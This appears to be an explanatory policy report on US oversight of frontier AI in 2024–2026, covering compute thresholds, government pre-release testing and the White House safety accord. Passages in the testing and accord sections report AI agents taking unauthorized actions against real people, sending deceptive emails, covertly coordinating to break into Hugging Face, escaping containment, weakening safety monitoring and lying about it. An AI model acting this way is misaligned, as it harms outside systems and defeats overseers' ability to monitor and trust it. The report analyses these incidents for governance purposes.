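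Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a cloud provider's duty to report foreigners' large training runs depended on its "knowledge" of them, which included awareness that a run was highly probable. A provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately not finding out what a customer was doing. It would know how many chips the customer rented and for how long, which is enough to estimate training compute roughly.

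This proposal also stalled, despite backing from both parties. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed it as not enacted in March 2025, and no final rule is known. The proposal partly carried out an order that Trump had signed in the last days of his first term, so the revocation of Biden's order removed only one of the two orders behind it. In 2026, Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* still called for identity checks, arguing that their absence had let Chinese organizations use restricted computing power undetected.

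BIS does not treat cloud services as exports, so a foreign company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent access to one. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for that access. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It was still pending in Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

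### Whether compute is a good measure of danger

Compute is a practical threshold because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will need before it starts, which made six months' notice possible. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute a useful proxy for a model's capabilities, because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks.

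Critics replied that the proxy is too crude. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the proposed rule's reliance on computing thresholds. The industry group Chamber of Progress made a more detailed argument against a later California law, saying that a computing threshold could flag harmless systems and miss smaller models that pose real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*.

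*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, new designs and more efficient algorithms can all make a model more capable without more compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses more of the capable models as methods improve. Extra compute can also add little capability. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

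A threshold that counts only training operations also leaves out the extra compute that "reasoning" models use on each answer, which gives them much of their ability. Epoch AI estimates undisclosed training compute for many models from their benchmark scores, but did not try this with reasoning models because the relationship between scores and training compute might differ.

Defenders mostly accept that compute is a poor final test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests using it as an initial filter to pick out models that need a closer look. It also mentions "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for better algorithms. Biden's order works fairly well as a filter, since developers who crossed the threshold only had to answer questions, and Commerce had to update the numbers regularly. The much lower biology threshold shows that the drafters knew a small model could be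 dangerous.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was a reasonable way to decide which developers had to answer questions, because questioning a developer unnecessarily took only some staff time. It would have been a bad basis for a ban or a license. It also did little about dangerous models trained with less compute, and Commerce could have fixed that only by lowering the threshold and questioning many more companies. The Trump administration's June 2026 order selects models by their cyber capabilities instead of compute.

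California's law still uses the threshold from Biden's revoked order, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* specifies that later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A Biden export rule of January 2025 used the same threshold to control the weights of closed models, but Commerce announced that May that it was rescinding the rule, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold, presuming that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks.

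### How many models cross the threshold

When BIS proposed its rule in September 2024, the threshold exceeded the training compute of all or nearly all models in use. The first model known to cross it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after the reporting duty ended. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10²⁵ but only two with estimates above 10²⁶, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶.

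Even that count of two is uncertain. Epoch AI labels the Claude figure speculative and gives a probable range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, which includes the threshold. For several other models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it could not give a number.

In 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ training operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one), and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 models above that level by the end of 2028. A reporting system designed for at most 15 companies would have needed either more staff or a higher threshold within a few years.

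Outsiders now have trouble checking those forecasts. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also estimated that training compute for frontier language models had been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used roughly 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Either developers have used their computing power for other things, such as experiments and running the models, or they have trained much larger models without publishing the figures. The reports required under the proposed rule would have told Commerce which explanation was correct.

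## Government testing of frontier models before release

Under Biden's reporting duty, officials learned only what developers had found in their own tests. Since 2024, US officials have also tested frontier models themselves, often before release. No law requires companies to allow this. Testing began under agreements between companies and a small office in the Commerce Department. In June 2026, Trump's order on AI innovation and security added a second channel for testing and gave its main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

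### The agreements with CAISI

The Commerce office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. According to MeriTalk, the office made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements remained in effect after Biden's order ended, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities.

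Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before release, test them again afterward and do related research. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards. A model that refuses to help with hacking may still be very good at it, so testers learn more from a version that does not refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements provide for testing in classified environments.

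By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The total includes tests done after release, so it doesn't show how many models officials tested before release. Two of the pre-release tests are public. The office and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December.

CAISI cannot stop a release. If it finds a serious flaw, it can tell the developer, who decides what to do. NIST therefore refers to "voluntary product improvements".

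Meta was not among the signatories. In June 2026, officials pressed it to join, and in August it attended a White House briefing on the new testing scheme.

That June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. CAISI's reports had been useful to outsiders; one from September 2025, for example, found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were far more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

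### The June 2026 order as a procedure

In May, the White House abruptly postponed Trump's signing of the order after inviting AI executives to the ceremony, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order Trump signed on June 2 was nearly identical to the draft, but it asks developers for up to 30 days of access instead of up to 90.

Section 3 of the order, as the White House published it, sets out a procedure with four steps:

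1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
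4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early.

Trusted partners get early access because a model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Defenders who get the model first can patch their systems before criminals have it. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

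The 30 days in the order end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no minimum or maximum for how long the partners have the model before everyone else, so a model could spend a month with the government and several more weeks with selected companies. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer can satisfy the order with two days of access, and it breaks no rule by offering none.

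The order does not specify what should happen after the tests. It sets no pass mark, requires no fixes and gives nobody the power to delay a release. It also doesn't mention CAISI, although NIST had announced a month earlier that CAISI was the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. NIST itself appears only as the channel through which officials consult the Commerce secretary.

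There is a decent case for having the NSA test models, because it knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian agency and can compare the flaws a model finds with those that are still secret. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill for civilian oversight, objects that AI governance belongs in an agency where people can see and question it.

The section on testing ends with a clause against licensing. The clause only stops officials from treating that section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

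### What happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports that the ban applied to foreigners inside the United States, and according to DW it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that night, presumably because it had no quick way to check its customers' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need nationality checks.

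The department lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the terms in a letter seen by Reuters and cited by DW, including a promise by Anthropic to detect and address security risks proactively. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick also wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks with the company making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. A small group of American cybersecurity firms, much like the trusted partners in Trump's order, had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before.

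The government approached OpenAI while Anthropic's case was still ongoing. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House offices for cyber policy and science asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of partners at first. Axios considers this the first time the US government asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to about 20 companies the next day.

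Accounts differ on who chose the companies in OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved them. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. If officials had to approve each company, they could veto OpenAI's customers, a much greater power than the executive order gives them.

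GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9. Later that month, Google announced it had given the government early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cybersecurity model.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which sets the detailed terms on which developers submit models. On August 3, a White House official announced that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of August 1. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

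The order called for officials to design the framework "with AI developers". OpenAI had said in a statement quoted by DW that it was working with officials on the framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Yet on August 4, hours before a White House briefing on the details, Semafor reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had still not seen them. The companies may have helped with parts of the framework without seeing all of it.

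Microsoft and Nvidia also attended the briefing, along with some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The participants accepted the arrangement. The public knows its terms only from people who were briefed or who spoke to someone who was. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account:

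- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
- Companies should submit a model when it is as close as possible to launch.
- Officials from several parts of the administration run the review, with no single agency in charge.
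- The model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees have limited access to it during the review.

The last of these terms may be the most demanding. AI companies use their unreleased models internally, including to write code, so a developer might lose much of the use of its best model for a month. The term would also be the first federal limit on internal use, which earlier proposals for regulating AI mostly did not restrict.

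The framework apparently exempts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* the day after the briefing. The June order does not require the exemption, since it defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities.

Exempting open-weight models is a strange choice on safety grounds. Testing before release matters more for these models because nobody can recall them afterward, whereas a company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June. The exemption also covers the models that most worry the US government, those from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though these developers would have been very unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review anyway. Nolan found that open-weight developers disagree about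 whether the exemption helps them. They avoid a regulatory hurdle, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on growing concern about AI threats. It was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and no public version is known to have appeared by early December. It is also hard to tell how much officials have used the framework. The reviews of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Google's cyber model came before it was finished, and the order does not require anyone to announce which models go through the process.

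### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* notes that he had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, when six of them signed a safety accord with the White House. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as another of its heads, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

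Trump did not specify any powers for the Super Intelligence Force, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that he outlined no specific actions or oversight. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

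A president can create a task force by announcing one, but the announcement gives the task force no new legal authority over companies. Its members can use the powers of their own offices. The FTC can act against a developer that deceives customers about a model's safety, and the Treasury helps run the June order's testing scheme. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, though the NSA also answers to the Department of War. None of them can require an AI developer to get a license.

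The force might still matter a lot in practice. The June order divides the work among many officials and puts none of them clearly in charge. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that Clayton's new job includes domestic technology and economic policy, so a company with a complaint about its review may now know whom to contact. Giving this job to an intelligence chief is unusual, and it makes the civilian oversight that Trahan wants look less likely.

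### Whether the scheme is voluntary in practice

In July, a White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI permission to release GPT-5.6, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), added that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and cited the executive order's clause on licensing.

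Several critics describe the scheme as de facto licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The Next Web argues that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview create a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. Before the framework was finished, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether it was truly voluntary among the open questions.

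The critics are right that taking part is not really optional for the leading developers. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, Anthropic's best models had been off the general market for almost two weeks. Officials did not need to threaten OpenAI, because it had seen what Commerce could do. The leading developers also want government contracts, and most had already agreed to tests by CAISI. Taking part probably is optional for smaller companies whose models are nowhere near the threshold, but the government has little interest in those models.

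Companies also have reasons to volunteer for testing. An early review may spare them a much more damaging intervention after launch, and hospitals and banks may prefer a model that the government has examined. Google may have had such reasons for giving officials early access in July, but the evidence doesn't show how much pressure it was under.

An informal system can be worse for a company than formal licensing. An agency that refuses a license normally has to give reasons, and the applicant can challenge them in court. If officials only ask a company to wait, there may be no decision to challenge. Export controls are formal, but the 2018 law behind most of them exempts the Commerce Department's actions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic might have argued that access to a model over the internet is not an export, since the department does not generally treat cloud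 services as exports. But its newest products were offline, which gave it a strong reason to negotiate instead.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping the benchmark tasks secret is easy to defend. Developers who knew them could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid the designation, and foreign hackers could learn which kinds of flaw the NSA looks for. The order therefore classifies the benchmarking process. It does not classify the framework, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order does not require the framework to be published either. Officials could publish the eligibility rules, the timetable and the terms of access without revealing any test.

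They have not explained why they keep these things private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argues that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only tech companies know what is in it.

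The framework's secrecy hurts smaller developers most directly. Big companies can ask the officials who wrote it, but a smaller company that missed the August briefing has to decide whether to opt in to terms it has never read, and can't plan a launch around a threshold it doesn't know. Stan (2026) makes this argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published.

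Axios could not establish whether any allied governments might qualify as trusted partners. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could end access for testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested American models for years.

People outside the process cannot judge whether the reviews work. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that if a reviewed model causes damage, a hidden process will give outsiders no way to tell whether someone applied it badly or the problem was impossible to foresee. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence. The pause in CAISI's reports makes the reviews even harder to judge, since those reports were the main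 public record of what US government testers had found.

### Whether 30 days is enough

Whether a month is long enough for testing depends on what the test is for. Running hacking benchmarks on a finished model probably takes days, so a month is plenty of time to decide whether the model crosses a threshold. The first reviews were fairly quick. The Commerce Department kept its controls on Anthropic's models for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to general release in 13 days.

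Finding out how a model behaves when it works on its own for long periods is much harder. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, with internet access and with important cyber safeguards turned off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The actions included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The researchers did not fully understand why the models did this. American reviewers had just spent weeks examining both models. They may have seen the same behavior and judged the safeguards adequate, but they published nothing that shows whether they did.

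A review just before launch can also come too late. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They then shared partial exploits and divided up the work. An NSA review at the end of development would not have prevented this, whether it lasted one month or three. Officials would have needed earlier access, or rules for how companies run their own tests, but the framework gives preference to models that are ready to launch.

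Developers keep changing a model until they release it, so results from an early version may not apply to the final one. But if testers find a serious flaw a few weeks before launch, the developer has little time to fix it and a strong incentive to release the model anyway. Testing an early version and then the final one would address both problems, but it would mean more work for everyone.

The trusted partners also need time, because a hospital or water utility can take months to install patches. The order does not guarantee these defenders even one week's head start.

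Longer reviews also have drawbacks. Leading developers release new models every few months, so the 90-day period in the May draft could have taken up much of a model's time at the frontier. Meanwhile, Chinese developers could release comparable open-weight models without any American review, and American defenders would still be waiting for the better tool.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a statute that would require developers to give the government access 45 days before release.

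| Scheme | Government access before release | Duty on developers? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, from August 2024 | No fixed period announced | No | In use |
| Draft order, May 2026 | Up to 90 days | No | Withdrawn before signing |
| Order of June 2, 2026 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No | In force, with unpublished terms |
| Warner bill | 45 days | Yes | Blocked in the Senate |

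Warner's bill would make its 45-day period mandatory, while the order only requests up to 30 days. That difference matters more than the 15 extra days. A statute would also give the requirement a firm legal basis, which a president would struggle to find in existing law. It wouldn't guarantee a good test, since officials could still waste the 45 days or withhold the results.

Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported on October 1 that a Republican objection had blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects, but a single objection sends it back to the ordinary process, which requires floor time and usually 60 votes to end debate. Two of Warner's other bills, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. Warner promised to keep pushing for the AI bill.

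## Safety pledges that companies made to the White House

The June 2026 order asks developers to let officials examine models before release. The White House has also asked companies for promises about their conduct outside that review, first under Biden in July 2023 and again under Trump in September 2026. No statute backs either set of promises, but a company that breaks one can still face legal consequences in other ways.

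### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first set of promises on July 21, 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. In short, each company promised to:

1. have its own staff and outsiders attack its models to find flaws, including biological and cyber risks;
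2. work toward sharing information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. invest in security to protect unreleased model weights;
4. give outsiders incentives to find and report flaws;
5. develop ways, such as watermarks, for people to tell when audio or images come from AI;
6. publish reports on what its models can do, where they fail and what people should not use them for;
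7. prioritize research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as detecting cancer early.

Some of these promises are much easier to break than others. A company breaks one if it doesn't publish a report on its new model, but almost any AI company could claim to be keeping the eighth, which is to develop AI that helps address society's greatest challenges.

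Another gap in the July version was that promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time. A company that lagged behind could therefore sign without having any model to which those promises applied. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the White House changed this for the second group of companies, whose promises covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

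### How well the companies kept them

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was slightly above half. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero on security means the researchers found no public evidence that the company had met the criteria. The company may still protect its weights, since companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defenses. Conversely, a company with a well-written security policy and careless staff could score well. The weight-security scores are therefore weak evidence of how secure the weights are, but much better evidence of how much companies disclose.

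Scoring companies after they signed also can't show what the commitments changed. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing reports on their models before July 2023 and might have continued without the commitments.

Still, an average of about half is poor, given that the companies helped write the promises and several could have met them by publishing a few pages. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that outsiders can verify. For example, a security auditor could confirm that a company meets a named standard without revealing how.

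### The break-ins of summer 2026

The 2023 commitments did little to address the main problem of the summer of 2026, which was AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) getting into other people's systems. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the Australian publication Information Age, the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

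Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In a September assessment, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta disclosed its own testing incident in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

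OpenAI faced reports of safety failures in September. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* links to the site's report that OpenAI paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. On September 29, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the story came out during a keynote speech by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman said that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

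### The accord, layer by layer

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House that same day. The other signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which later White House statements list under its owner, SpaceX. All of them except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, among the first to sign in 2023, did not sign the accord.

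Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should implement" four layers of controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The bottom layer consists of internal controls, which monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. These controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, a clause clearly prompted by the events of the summer.

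The next layer is an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether anyone fixes the problems they reveal. Such a team might have noticed that Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. At the top, an independent board committee receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team and the external assessor, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

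Large companies have long checked their accounts through layers similar to the accord's. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and about $27 million from selling Enron other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which introduced three safeguards that the accord lacks: it bars auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, puts independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, and set up a body to inspect audit firms.

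The accord does not define who may do an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a critical gap. A firm could help a developer design its controls, agree to a narrow scope and then issue a favorable report on its own work. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from strict rules on who may do them, but the Enron scandal suggests the worry is justified.

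The word "independent" is just as vague when applied to the board. Fortune reported that most of Anthropic's board is elected by a trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace any director. Despite this difference, both companies could set up a committee that fits the wording.

The accord also has no penalties and no one to enforce it. TechSpot says companies seem free to choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings. Not requiring publication is a step back from 2023, when companies at least promised public reports on their models. Anyone repeating Wang and colleagues' exercise for the accord would have very little to score. The accord also doesn't require a company to tell the victims when its model breaks into their systems, which was the Australian government's main complaint.

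Even "should" leaves some room for argument, since it can be read as advice. But the signatories committed to the measures whether or not they become law, so a company that ignored them completely could hardly claim to have promised nothing.

### What the signatories have done since

The accord included no deadlines. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which now coordinates federal work on AI, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3, the task force met with the six companies and the White House announced deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

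| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What would let outsiders check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | An announcement, which the accord does not require |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and terms of work |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
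| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The text of the standards |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping the accord | The date, membership and conclusions of the meeting |

The order of these steps is strange. Companies have to hire an auditor a month before the standards the auditor will apply are due. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, when the new standards document may be all there is to review. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so the committee could easily meet before it has any audit findings.

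The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This wording also leaves unclear whether the auditor would do the monitoring itself. Under the accord, the auditor is supposed to check whether the company's monitoring works, so an auditor that did the monitoring would have to check its own work.

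No signatory is known to have named its auditor for the accord by early December. Individual companies have otherwise done rather different things:

- **OpenAI** has disclosed the most. Fortune counted 19 published cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June. Four days later the company described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied it.
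- **Anthropic** filed to go public on October 26. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the accord only "a start".
- **Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI** have agreed to the December timetable, but little else they have done under the accord is public.

OpenAI's cases from October are a problem for the accord's whole design. If an agent can switch off the monitoring and then lie about it, the layers above may receive reassuring reports because the monitoring has stopped working. The internal team would have to test the monitoring, for example by planting bad behavior to see whether anything catches it.

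### How a broken pledge could end up in court

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that it isn't legally binding. A court probably wouldn't enforce it as a contract, because the companies received nothing definite in exchange for their promises and the parties don't seem to have meant to create legal duties. But several laws punish public promises that mislead people.

The main applicable law is a ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The commission has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and that it mattered to the consumer's choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. According to TechSpot, Zuckerberg said the companies made the accord to assure the American public that their technology was trustworthy. The commission could use that statement as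 strong evidence that the promise was aimed at consumers.

The process is slow, though. A first offense usually leads to an order about future conduct rather than a fine. In 2012, Facebook accepted such an order after the commission accused it of breaking its privacy promises. The commission later found that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

These cases depend heavily on wording. If a company announces in January that an independent auditor has approved its controls when none has, the statement is false. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to "aim" to convene a committee. The commission would also have to be willing to bring the case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the December meeting at which the companies agreed on their dates. He might take a broken promise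 personally, or he might not want to draw attention to the failure of the administration's accord.

Every state has its own law against deceptive practices, which its attorney general can enforce independently. Many of these laws allow fines for a first offense, and attorneys general have already applied them to claims about AI. In 2024, the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI to hospitals and advertised an extremely low rate of serious errors. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about how it measured accuracy.

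Investors in Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia can also sue, because securities law forbids public companies to mislead investors about anything important. They usually have to prove that the company knew its statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money as a result. Suits over vague promises tend to fail. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which its chief executive had violated, because such codes are "inherently aspirational". A lawyer for an AI company would try to argue that the phrase "should implement" is aspirational too.

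Concealing an incident is riskier than missing a target. Alphabet warned investors that security failures could harm its business but did not mention that it had already found a bug that exposed data from its social network Google+. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue over the omission, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a broad warning would not protect the company if it concealed a specific serious failure.

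A customer can also make a pledge enforceable by copying it into a contract. A bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to have its controls audited every year and share the results, and could cancel or claim damages if the developer didn't comply. This probably works better than suing over the accord, but it protects only customers with enough bargaining power to get the clause. It usually doesn't protect the owners of a system that an agent breaks into, because they have no contract with the developer.

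California has made some of these pledges binding. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is trivial for a company of Google's size, but the law does make an official responsible for checking compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state.

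### Whether companies can police themselves

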